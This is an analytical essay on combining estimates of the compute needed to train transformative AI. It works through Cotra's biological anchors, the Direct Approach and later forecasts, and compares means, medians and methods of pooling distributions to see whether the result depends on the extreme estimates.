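# Combining estimates of the compute needed for advanced AI, and testing whether the result depends on the extreme ones

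## What the estimates are and how one number is made from them

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence often start from computing power. Developers train a modern AI system by running it on many examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the numbers inside it until the errors are small enough. Larger systems with longer training have tended to be more capable. A forecaster can therefore ask how much computation it would take to train a future system, and when a developer could afford it. Published estimates of the computation needed differ by a factor of more than ten billion, and anyone who wants a single date has to combine them.

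The unit in these forecasts is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that a computer stores with a decimal point. FLOP measure an amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure how fast it is done. Forecasters write these large amounts with exponents, so 1e28 is a 1 followed by 28 zeros and 3e34 is a 3 followed by 34 zeros. Each factor of ten is one order of magnitude (OOM), so 1e28 and 1e31 are three OOMs apart, a factor of a thousand.

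A compute requirement is the FLOP it would take to train a system of a stated capability with the algorithms of a stated year. The definition includes the year because researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with less computation. Effective compute is FLOP multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms since a reference year. If algorithms became four times as efficient between 2020 and 2030, a training run of 1e28 FLOP in 2030 would have an effective compute of 4e28 FLOP in 2020 terms.

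Nobody knows how much compute a system that does not exist yet will need, so forecasters describe the requirement with a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of probability over the possible values according to how likely each one is. The median is the value with half the probability on either side, and the mean is the ordinary average. The two can be very far apart when the values differ by many OOMs. For example, the median of 1e30, 1e32 and 1e40 FLOP is 1e32, but the mean is about 3e39, almost all of which comes from the largest estimate.

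### The six anchors

The best-known attempt to combine such estimates is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which Ajeya Cotra wrote as an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra tried to estimate when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" AI (TAI) model. She told the interviewer Daniel Filan that by this she meant software that makes economic growth about ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years. She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and looked for quantities in biology, called anchors, that might indicate how much compute is needed to train an artificial equivalent. She chose six anchors, gave each its own distribution, and weighted each by her probability that it describes the true requirement.

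| Anchor | What Cotra counts | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation of one human brain from birth to age 32, raised by about three OOMs because machines learn less efficiently than people | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | The training of a brain-scale neural network that gets feedback after seconds or minutes of experience | 1e31 | 20% |
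| Genome | The training of a network with brain-scale computation but only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, and feedback after years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | The training of a brain-scale neural network that gets feedback after hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The training of a brain-scale neural network that gets feedback after months or years | 1e38 | 15% |
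| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | A requirement larger than the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution estimates each multiply a rate of computation by a length of time. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 1e15 FLOP/s, and 32 years are about 1e9 seconds, so one lifetime comes to 1e24 FLOP. She then raised this by three orders of magnitude, partly because existing systems already needed far more experience than a person gets, though she calls this step somewhat arbitrary. For evolution, she supposed that about 1e21 animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system about as powerful as a nematode worm's (some 10,000 FLOP/s). Together they would perform 1e25 FLOP every second, which over roughly 1e16 seconds comes to about 1e41 FLOP.

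For the neural networks and the genome she used a formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second, and F is the computation the model performs in that time. Cotra set the median of F at 1e16, ten times her figure for the brain. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and K × P^α is the number of episodes of length H that a network with P parameters needs. K and α come from the behaviour of existing networks.

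Most of the gap between the three network anchors comes from H. Its median is 32 seconds for the short horizon, 8.8 hours for the medium and about a year for the long. A year is about a million times longer than 32 seconds, which accounts for six of the seven OOMs between 1e31 and 1e38. Cotra calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. The horizon would be very short for a model that learned by predicting the next word. But if a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and natural selection shaped that ability over generations, the horizon might be months or years.

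The estimates are wide distributions around their medians. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a long tail towards higher values and the evolution anchor a long tail towards lower ones, so both extremes put some of their probability near the middle. She also removed all probability below 1e23 FLOP and a decreasing share of it from there up to 1e27. AlphaStar, an AI system that played the video game StarCraft, took about 1e23 FLOP to train and was in her account the most compute-intensive run of 2019. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough for a transformative model, some company would already have built one. The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and moved its median from 1e27 to 1e28. It removed about 10% of the short-horizon network distribution and hardly changed the rest.

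Cotra set the weights by judgement, and she told Filan that this was the most subjective part of the exercise. She thought there was about a 90% chance that the compute in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough, and about an 80% chance that the compute in the long-horizon network anchor, or less, would be. She then gave the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors 35% between them, and the medium horizon, which she thought most likely, 30%. That left 15% for the long horizon and 10% for evolution. These last two weights are remainders, so a reader who disputes the 80% or the 90% will get different ones.

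Part 3 of Cotra's report is the best source of figures for repeating the calculation, because later summaries differ. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives the short-horizon network a weight of 15% and the long-horizon network 20%, with medians of 1e32 and 1e37. An input error of one order of magnitude is small compared with the range of the anchors, but large enough to spoil a test of whether the centre moves by that much.

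### From a requirement to a date

Cotra combined the anchors into a weighted mixture by multiplying each anchor's distribution by its weight and adding the results. If a given amount of FLOP covers 90% of the lifetime distribution, half of the short-horizon distribution and none of the others, the combined probability that it suffices is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.5, or 14.5%. The 10% weight on "none of these" adds nothing at any amount of FLOP, because Cotra assumed that in that case no one would build transformative AI this century. She told Filan that the combined requirement spans about 22 OOMs.

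Three trends determine how far along this distribution a developer can reach in a given year. Spending and hardware prices set the FLOP that money can buy, while better algorithms lower the requirement, shifting the whole distribution towards smaller numbers over time. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists Cotra's values: a largest training run of $1 billion in 2025, spending that doubles every 2.5 years after that, a price of compute that halves every 2.5 years, and a requirement that halves every 2 to 3.5 years depending on the anchor. Cotra capped spending on a run at 1% of the largest economy's output, after which it grows only with that economy. According to Epoch AI, Cotra also assumed that the fall in prices levels off after six OOMs.

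A rough calculation with constant rates shows how these pieces yield a date. Over ten years, spending and FLOP per dollar each grow 16-fold. If the requirement halves every three years, algorithms contribute another factor of ten. The product is about 2,600, or 3.4 OOMs per decade. In her 2022 revision, Cotra expected a dollar to buy 3.8e18 FLOP in 2025, so $1 billion would buy about 4e27. Five years of better algorithms turn that into roughly 1e28 of effective compute in 2020 terms, which already equals the lifetime median. The medium-horizon median of 3e34 is about six and a half OOMs higher, and at 3.4 OOMs per decade a developer reaches it in the mid-2040s. This calculation leaves out the ceilings, which most delay the anchors that require the most compute.

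On these trends, if the central FLOP estimate is wrong by a factor of ten (one OOM), the projected date shifts by about three years. An error in the trends can shift the date more, because the error accumulates with every year of the projection.

In Cotra's model, the chance that the necessary compute would be affordable was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to Epoch AI. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 for her overall forecast. In August 2022 she moved that forecast to 2040.

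### The claim that the extremes cancel

In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He judged a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, mostly because he thought Cotra had set the growth rates for effective compute too low. He was much less critical of the anchors. He agreed with critics that some were strange, but thought this had hardly mattered. "The highest and lowest anchors cancel out," he wrote, which leaves the average near the most plausible anchor, a brain-scale network with a horizon of hours to days. By his account, using only that anchor would barely change the model's estimates. He suggested that this might be the method working as intended, since it averages many anchors and gives more weight to the plausible ones, or that it might be luck. He thought it was still hard to tell which.

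Alexander gives no figures for the change, and some of his numbers differ from Cotra's (he has 1e45 FLOP for evolution and counts five anchors). Her medians and weights do make the claim look reasonable at first sight. The lifetime anchor is about 6.5 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon network, and the evolution anchor is about 6.5 above it. The anchors that need less compute than the medium-horizon network have 35% of the weight, and so do those that need more, if "none of these" is counted among them.

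That symmetry depends a good deal on Cotra's judgment, however. She raised the lifetime anchor by three OOMs but left the evolution anchor at its raw count. She believed that researchers could improve on natural selection in fairly simple ways, which argues for a lower evolution anchor, but she treated this as offset by the possibility that she had undercounted evolution's computation, and called the decision an easy fudge. Both choices are defensible, but a different forecaster could have made either of them the other way, and the two extremes would then not have been equally far from the middle.

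Alexander also conflates a result with one possible explanation for it. The result is that the centre stays put when the other anchors are removed, and his explanation is that the high and low anchors pull on it equally in opposite directions. The centre could also stay put because most of the estimates lie close to it, so the extremes had little influence to begin with. The difference matters because if two large opposite pulls hold the centre in place, revising one of them, or finding that it was a mistake, will move the centre. His claim is also about the model's output, which is a date. At three years per OOM, the date can look steady while the FLOP figure behind it changes a good deal.

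To find out which case applies, a forecaster first has to put the estimates on a common footing, since a requirement for 2020 algorithms and one for 2026 algorithms are different quantities. Then she chooses a scale and an average, and decides how to treat extreme estimates before seeing how each treatment changes the answer. Only after that does she delete estimates, both individually and from one end at a time, and recompute the centre. If the centre changes little, she has to check how much of the weight lies near it and how much of the stability comes from high and low estimates offsetting each other. Finally, she reports the centre, the range around it and how the deletions changed both.

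## Putting different compute estimates on a common footing

A forecaster can average two compute estimates only if they refer to the same capability, the same kind of computation and the algorithms of the same year. Published estimates often differ on all three.

The choice of capability can change a compute estimate by several orders of magnitude. Cotra asked about AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff asked about AI that can do every cognitive task people now do for pay. His default requirement is 1e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He sets the requirement for the easiest 20% of those tasks four orders of magnitude lower, at 1e32, and his formula gives about 5e33 for half of the tasks. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post by a group of forecasters, uses a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, which can replace the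 entire coding staff of a company building advanced AI. It also mentions a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 under one definition of human-level AI and 2116 under another.

Some estimates give the FLOP/s needed to run a system, and others give the total FLOP needed to train it. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 1e10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train. An estimate of the compute needed to run a system can be an input to a training estimate, as Cotra's brain figure is, but it doesn't belong in the same average.

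### Converting a requirement to present algorithms

To turn a requirement for 2020 algorithms into one for 2026, the forecaster divides by the efficiency gained in between:

Requirement in 2026 = requirement in 2020 ÷ 10^(g × 6)

Here g is the rate of algorithmic progress in OOMs per year, and the result depends heavily on it. This is what happens to the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, 3e34 FLOP:

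| Rate of algorithmic progress | OOMs per year | Reduction over six years | Requirement with 2026 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every three years, within Cotra's range | 0.1 | 4-fold | 8e33 |
| Epoch AI, low end | 0.24 | 29-fold | 1e33 |
| Epoch AI, central | 0.4 | 250-fold | 1e32 |
| Epoch AI, high end | 0.78 | 45,000-fold | 7e29 |

Epoch AI took its rates of algorithmic progress from a study of computer vision, with an 80% interval of 0.24 to 0.78 OOMs a year. Progress in systems that might transform the economy could be faster or slower, so Epoch AI multiplies the rate by a factor from an internal poll, with a median of about two thirds. It also caps the total gain, because algorithms can't improve forever. The conversion therefore has its own error, which spans about three OOMs over six years.

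If the forecaster applies one rate to every estimate, they all move by the same number of OOMs and the distances between them stay the same. Cotra uses separate rates, so the distances change. Over six years, a halving time of two years lowers a requirement by 0.9 OOMs, while a halving time of 3.5 years lowers it by 0.5.

The growth rate g should include only improvements in algorithms. Forethought, a research group, estimates that effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, but that includes larger training runs as well as better algorithms. Using this figure as g would cut the requirement by six OOMs instead of 2.4, and would count the growth in spending and hardware twice when the requirement is converted into a date.

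Effective compute is also a problematic unit, because the size of a gain depends on which performance one measures. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses a definition from Epoch AI's researchers, in which a gain is the increase in scale that would have produced the same performance without any innovation. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the Automated Coder forecast, raised this problem in August 2026, when its website began to show the Epoch Capabilities Index by default in place of effective compute. Its forecasters added that it seems increasingly doubtful that a single quantity of training compute determines what a model can do. The rate at which compute requirements fall in image recognition may be a poor guide to how quickly they fall for a system that has to carry out projects lasting months.

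### The estimates available now

Carlsmith's report is the main source for the brain's computation. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- The mechanistic method asks how many FLOP/s it takes to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. Carlsmith found estimates of 1e13 to 1e17 plausible.
- The functional method starts from a part of the brain that software can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole. He gave this less weight, partly because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain.
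- The limit method derives a ceiling from the brain's energy use and Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information.
- The communication method infers computation from how much information the brain moves around. He discussed it only briefly.

Joe Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimates 1e21 and thinks even that is too low.

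Earlier forecasters, whose work Carlsmith discusses, compared such figures directly with the speed of computers. Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010 when he wrote in 1988, and for 2040 when he wrote in 1999. Ray Kurzweil, writing in about 2000, predicted the late 2020s. But fast hardware is not enough without training. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer, at about 4e17 FLOP/s, was already above Carlsmith's whole plausible range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Converting that range to a training figure requires an assumption about how long training lasts. Over the 32-year lifetime that Cotra uses, or 1e9 seconds, the range comes to between 1e22 and 1e26 FLOP, before any allowance for machines that learn less efficiently than people. All of Cotra's anchors except evolution depend on a brain figure of this kind.

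Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, tried to do without the brain. They objected that Cotra's method has many free variables, which leave its range very wide, and makes no predictions about intermediate milestones that anyone could check. Their alternative, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, starts from language models, which write by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The prediction error of such a model, its loss, falls along a smooth curve as the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D increase:

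Loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no amount of training removes. The further a model's error is above E, the more its text differs from human text, and the less of it an expert would have to read to tell the two apart. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model is at least as competent as a person if an expert can't distinguish their work. They choose a length of text that must pass for human, calculate the excess error that allows this, and use it to find N, D and the training compute, which is about 6 × N × D.

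With Epoch AI's central settings, an ideal judge needs about 1.76/ε tokens to be 90% sure, where ε is the excess error per token, measured in natural logarithms. Epoch AI assumes that a human judge needs about 53 times as much text. If the model has to fool the human judge for about 21,000 tokens, the middle of Epoch AI's range and several times the length of a typical scientific paper, ε can be at most 0.0044. The combination of N and D that reaches this error with the least compute requires about 5e34 FLOP with 2023 algorithms.

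This number is very sensitive to the choice of length. With these exponents, a text ten times as long raises the compute requirement by about 6.5 OOMs, so Epoch AI's 80% interval for the length, from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, alone spreads the requirement over about 13 OOMs. The factor of 53, which comes from an internal poll, has a similar effect. The Direct Approach uses measured data, but its answer depends mostly on these two judgements, and its range is not obviously narrower than Cotra's.

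The figure is also an upper bound because, as Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains, AI might do science more efficiently than by imitating scientists, or might transform the economy by some other route. To allow for this, Epoch AI moved each value in the distribution towards 1e25 FLOP, roughly the largest training run at the time, keeping five sevenths of its distance from that point in orders of magnitude. That turns 5e34 into about 8e31. The direction of this correction is reasonable, but its size is a guess. Averaging the uncorrected bound with central estimates would be a mistake.

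Epoch AI revised the model several times, and the median date also depends on the edition. One edition gives 2029, while Convergence Analysis reports 2033 from another.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson and the builders of GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation and growth, both took the compute requirement from Cotra's biological method and added a model of how AI would speed up AI research. Davidson's 1e36 is therefore not independent evidence about the requirement. His settings originally gave 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, which both grew faster than he had expected, the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034. It is better to collect requirements than dates, since the date can move by a decade while the requirement stays the same.

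The AI Futures forecasters base their estimate on a trend instead of the brain. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete reliably. The forecasters fit the growth of this time horizon to effective compute, guess what horizon an Automated Coder would have, and take the compute at which the trend reaches it. The horizon is hard to guess: Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether a horizon of 100 years would be needed. He also found that assuming an exponential trend instead of a faster-than-exponential one moved the forecast for the milestone five years later, to 2034.

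In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which its forecasters prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. At Forethought's rate of tenfold growth in effective compute a year, that puts the requirement about 1.8 OOMs above the effective compute of mid-2026. Comparing it with Cotra's figures also requires the effective compute of the mid-2026 frontier in 2020 terms.

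The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent estimates would be, because the same people set the parameters and all three methods feed the same model. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Someone collecting estimates of required compute should leave out Forethought's figure of 1e28 FLOP, which is a starting assumption rather than an estimate. Forethought supposes that a developer uses that much compute to train an AI capable of fully automating AI research, and estimates that training could then become about four orders of magnitude more efficient before it matched human learning.

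The table puts the training estimates in 2026 terms, with algorithmic progress of 0.4 OOMs a year.

| Estimate | Capability | FLOP and year of algorithms | FLOP with 2026 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, medium-horizon anchor | Growth about ten times faster | 3e34 (2020) | 1e32 |
| Davidson, all tasks | Every paid cognitive task | 1e36 (2022) | 3e34 |
| Davidson, 20% of tasks | The easiest fifth of those tasks | 1e32 (2022) | 3e30 |
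| Epoch AI, Direct Approach, upper bound | Text that passes for a scientist's | 5e34 (2023) | 3e33 |
| Epoch AI, Direct Approach, corrected | Text that passes for a scientist's | 8e31 (2023) | 5e30 |

The rows still describe different capabilities, and no formula converts between them. A forecaster has to pick one target capability and either drop the estimates for other capabilities or adjust them by a stated number of OOMs. I would not trust an average of this table as it stands.

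### How Epoch AI combined several models

Epoch AI's 2023 literature review is the most careful published attempt to combine models of this kind. It combined forecast dates for advanced AI, so each entry included assumptions about spending and hardware as well as any compute requirement. Eight staff members weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions and method were to be essentially right, and Epoch AI averaged the weights.

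| Model | Basis | Chance by 2050 | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | Compute requirement | 47% | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | Past failures to build such AI | 11% | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | How often the economy has changed its mode of growth | 8% | 0.16 |
| Insights-based model | Pace of major discoveries in AI | 8% | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | When people could simulate a brain | 25% | 0.03 |

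Most models gave probabilities for only some years, so Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve to each and then combined the curves in a weighted mixture, as Cotra had done with her anchors. It used a mixture because each model starts from different assumptions, and a model's weight represents the probability that its assumptions are true. The combined forecast gave a 27% chance of advanced AI by 2050 and a median arrival year of 2089.

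Epoch AI treated five judgement-based forecasts differently. These came from surveys, forecasting groups and individuals who had already taken many considerations into account, so Epoch AI combined them with a weighted geometric mean of odds (the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). Their median was 2045. Epoch AI warned that the forecasts did not all define the milestone the same way, and that the combined dates were sensitive to the weights and even more so to the averaging method.

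The staff's weights show how large the first effect is. One member gave Cotra's model a weight of 0.83 and another gave it 0.14. Averaging the five probabilities for 2050 gives about 41% with the first member's weights and about 16% with the second's.

### How the list fixes the answer

Deciding what counts as a separate estimate affects the result before anyone assigns weights. In Epoch AI's review, three of the five models extrapolate from historical base rates. Weighting all five models equally gives a 20% chance of advanced AI by 2050. Grouping the three base-rate models as one approach, and weighting it equally with compute and brain emulation, gives 27%. Neither way of counting is the correct one, but the choice between them accounts for the whole seven-point difference.

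The same thing can happen with compute requirements. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two entries from the table, the corrected Direct Approach at 5e30 and Davidson's 3e34, and averages the exponents. The centre is about 4e32. She then adds GATE and another model, both of which take their requirements from the biological method, and enters both at Davidson's figure. The biological method's share of the weight rises from a half to three quarters, and the centre moves to about 3e33, almost an OOM higher, without any new evidence.

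Copied estimates can be hard to spot. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers published a timelines model that is a simplified version of the AI Futures model, though the two have different names and come from different organisations. It helps to group estimates by the source of their compute requirement and give each group one weight, shared among its members. If the members differ, as Cotra's and Davidson's figures do, the difference helps show how uncertain the method is.

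Missing estimates are harder to deal with because there is nothing to group. Epoch AI left out forecasts that came with little explanation, such as Kokotajlo's at the time, and influential work without an explicit forecast, such as David Roodman's model of long-run economic growth. This is a sensible rule for a review, but it selects for people who think the question has a numerical answer. Carlsmith similarly thought that his selection of experts plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower FLOP/s figures, since he had spoken to those who were willing to talk and whom others recommended.

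Leaving out forecasters who decline to give a number can lower the median substantially. Suppose seven forecasters estimate the requirement at 1e28, 1e30, 1e31, 1e32, 1e34, 1e35 and 1e36 FLOP, and three others decline because they think no affordable amount of compute would be enough. The median of the seven is 1e32. If the three refusals count as values above all the others, the median of the ten lies between 1e34 and 1e35, more than two OOMs higher, and the top of the range has no numerical value. Cotra's 10% on "none of these" is a way to keep such opinions in the calculation.

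Some people decline to give an estimate for other reasons, such as believing that compute is the wrong measure or that nobody can know. Counting them as high estimates would misrepresent their views. The forecaster should report how many people declined and why, and calculate the central estimate both with and without those who meant "more than any of these".

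## Choosing a scale and an average

The weighted average of the medians of Cotra's six anchors is about 1e40 FLOP or about 3e34 FLOP, depending on the type of average. Cotra also gives 10% to "none of these", which has no value to average, so the calculations here leave it out and divide the other weights by their 90% total.

| Centre | Result | Year a developer could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean of the FLOP figures | 1.1e40 FLOP | about 2060 |
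| Weighted mean of the exponents | 34.55, or 3.5e34 FLOP | about 2044 |
| Weighted median | 3e34 FLOP | about 2044 |

The years are calculated assuming effective compute starts at 1e28 FLOP in 2025 and grows by 3.4 orders of magnitude a decade, with no limits on spending or hardware.

To find the mean in FLOP, the forecaster multiplies each median by its weight and adds the products. The evolution anchor contributes 0.10 × 1e41, or 1e40, which is almost all of the mean. The long-horizon network contributes 1.5e37, nearly 700 times less. The medium-horizon network has three times the weight of the evolution anchor but contributes only 9e33, about a million times less. If the forecaster drops the evolution anchor, the mean falls about 600-fold, to 1.9e37, and nearly all of that comes from the long-horizon network. If she drops that network too, the mean is 1.4e34.

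Changing the weights would hardly help, because the largest weight is six times the smallest while the largest median is 13 OOMs above the smallest. The evolution anchor's weight would have to fall from 10% to about one in 11 million for it to contribute no more than the medium-horizon network, and nobody can judge a hypothesis's plausibility that finely.

The mean in FLOP also depends on how uncertain each estimate is. Suppose the exponent of a requirement follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred at 28 with a standard deviation of 2. The median is 1e28 FLOP, but the mean is about 4e32 because the values in the upper tail are so large. With a standard deviation of 3, the median is the same but the mean is about 2e38, so a forecaster who becomes less sure in both directions raises her mean by almost six OOMs.

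The ordinary mean is the right figure for expected compute use. Suppose a company will train 100 models, half of which need 1e24 FLOP and half 1e26, and it can't tell in advance which are which. It will use about 5e27 FLOP in total, or 5e25 per model, which is the ordinary mean. The mean of the exponents is 25, which corresponds to 1e25 FLOP per model, so a compute budget based on it would be about five times too small.

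The same reasoning would hold for a single model if the developer were committed to paying for however much compute the model needed, but no developer could make that commitment for Cotra's anchors. At 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar, 1.1e40 FLOP costs about 3e21 dollars, which is tens of millions of times the world's annual output. A developer with a limited budget needs to know the probability that the requirement falls within that budget, which an average does not give.

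Exponents are the natural scale for averaging compute estimates when the goal is to forecast dates. A commenter on the blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* suggests, as a rule of thumb, taking the mean on the scale where the quantity you care about is linear, then converting back. As long as each extra OOM of compute delays the date by the same amount, about three years, the mean of the exponents corresponds to the mean of the dates. The ceilings on spending and hardware prices weaken this correspondence for the most demanding anchors.

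Errors in these estimates also tend to multiply. Cotra's formula for the network anchors is a product, so a horizon that is ten times too long or too short shifts the requirement by one OOM. She uses a log scale for her short horizon, which runs from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds with equal probability for each factor of ten. The median she quotes, 32 seconds, is the midpoint on that scale, while the ordinary mean is about 145 seconds.

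### How many wrong estimates a centre can withstand

The breakdown point of an average is the smallest share of the estimates that must be wrong for the average to move without limit. For a mean it is zero, because a single estimate with any weight can move the mean without limit if it is wrong by enough. This holds for exponents as well as FLOP, although the damage is much smaller with exponents. Suppose an error in the evolution calculation had produced 1e60 FLOP instead of 1e41. The mean in FLOP would rise by 19 OOMs, and the median would not move. The mean of the exponents would rise by 2.1, which corresponds to a new estimate of about 4.5e36 FLOP, because the evolution anchor has a ninth of the weight.

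The median has a breakdown point of 50%. No sensible average can do better, because once half the estimates are wrong, nobody can tell from the numbers alone which half to believe. Trimmed means, which drop the extreme values, and winsorized means, which pull them in, have breakdown points between those of the mean and the median.

The median has two other advantages for compute estimates. It is the same whether the forecaster works in FLOP or in exponents, except when the weight divides exactly in half between two values. The forecaster can also count the 10% on "none of these" as a value above the evolution anchor, and the median is still 3e34 because the four lowest anchors have 65% of the weight. The mean of the exponents needs a specific number for that 10%. Using 1e45 FLOP would bring the mean to 35.6, and using 1e60 would bring it to 37.1.

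A high breakdown point keeps the median from moving without limit, but a median of six values can still jump a long way from one value to the next. The nearest anchor above 3e34 is the long-horizon network at 1e38. If a forecaster moved slightly more than 20 percentage points of weight from the three lowest anchors to the two highest, the median would jump 3.5 OOMs.

### Combining whole distributions

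Cotra's anchors are distributions, and a forecaster has to combine the whole distributions to estimate how likely a given amount of compute is to be enough. In the formulas below, x is the exponent in a requirement of 10^x FLOP, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. F₁(x) is the probability, according to estimate 1, that 10^x FLOP is enough. The density f₁(x) measures how much of the probability lies close to x. Q₁(p) is the value of x at which F₁(x) equals p, so Q₁(0.5) is the median of estimate 1.

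- The linear pool, which Cotra used, averages the probabilities at each amount of compute: F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + …
- Quantile averaging takes the average of the 10th percentiles, the average of the medians, and so on for every percentile: Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + w₂Q₂(p) + …
- The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities, each raised to the power of its weight: f(x) = c × f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ × … The constant c makes the total probability 1.

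The logarithmic pool is thus a geometric average of the densities. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) describes the other two methods, the linear pool and quantile averaging, as vertical and horizontal averaging. If each estimate is a curve that rises from 0% to 100% as compute increases, the linear pool averages the heights of the curves at each amount of compute, and quantile averaging averages the amounts of compute at each height.

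The linear pool and the logarithmic pool give the same distribution whether the estimates are expressed in FLOP or as exponents, but the result of quantile averaging depends on the scale. If two equally weighted estimates have medians of 1e28 and 1e41 FLOP, averaging the medians as exponents gives 3e34 FLOP, while averaging them in FLOP gives 5e40.

The linear pool is also the only one of these methods that can include "none of these" without assigning it an amount of compute. On her charts, Cotra represented this option with an arbitrary dummy distribution and noted that its location doesn't affect her dates. That is true in a linear pool as long as the dummy lies beyond any affordable amount of compute, but in a quantile average, moving the dummy up by ten OOMs would raise every percentile by one OOM.

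### Two estimates thirteen orders of magnitude apart

The methods can produce combined distributions with the same centre that are otherwise very different. For example, suppose two estimates have equal weight, one centred at the lifetime anchor's exponent of 28 and the other at the evolution anchor's 41, and each is normal in its exponent with a standard deviation of 2. These distributions are much simpler than Cotra's, and narrower than some of them, but they make the arithmetic easy to check.

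| | Linear pool | Quantile averaging | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre (mean and median exponent) | 34.5 | 34.5 | 34.5 |
| Standard deviation, in OOMs | 6.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability within 1 OOM of the centre | 0.3% | 38% | 38% |
| Probability that 1e31 FLOP is enough | 47% | 4% | 4% |

The linear pool keeps both original humps, with almost no probability between them. Reporting only its centre, about 3e34 FLOP, would therefore give a value that is unlikely under both estimates. The quantile average has a single hump around the same value. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) explains that it keeps the shape of the originals because each percentile of a normal distribution is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, so averaging the percentiles averages the means and the standard deviations separately.

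The logarithmic pool gives the same result here because the two spreads are equal. Before rescaling, the product of the two densities adds up to only about 0.5%, so c must be nearly 200 to bring the total to 100%. A large c means that the estimates barely overlap, and a forecaster should report it along with the pool.

When the estimates have different spreads, the three methods also give different centres. If the low estimate has a standard deviation of 1 and the high one has a standard deviation of 4, the quantile average is still centred at 34.5, but the logarithmic pool is centred at 28.8 because it favours the narrower estimate. The linear pool has a mean of 34.5 and a median of 30.6. A narrow distribution may come from someone who knows more or from someone who hasn't thought of the ways they could be wrong, and the logarithmic pool gives both the same extra weight.

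The centres also respond differently to the weights. With equal spreads again, changing the weights from 50:50 to 55:45 in favour of the low estimate moves the centre of the quantile average from 34.5 to 33.9. The median of the linear pool drops nearly four OOMs, to 30.7, because the region it crosses contains almost no probability.

A single wrong estimate can therefore move the median of a linear pool a long way, but only within limits. If the wrong estimate has the evolution anchor's share of the weight, about 11%, the median stays between the 44th and 56th percentiles of the other estimates combined, however large the error. The median of a quantile average has no such limit, because it is an average of the individual medians, and one wrong value can move an average any distance.

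### Which of the methods gives the right width

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) showed in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* that simple averages of probabilities and of quantiles always have the same mean, and that the quantile average always has the lower variance. The survey *Forecast combinations* (2022) attributes the difference to disagreement about the mean, which widens a linear pool but not a quantile average. In the two-estimate example, each distribution has a variance of 4. The means lie 6.5 on either side of the centre, so disagreement adds 6.5², or 42.25, to the linear pool's variance. The total is 46.25, which gives the standard deviation of 6.8 in the table.

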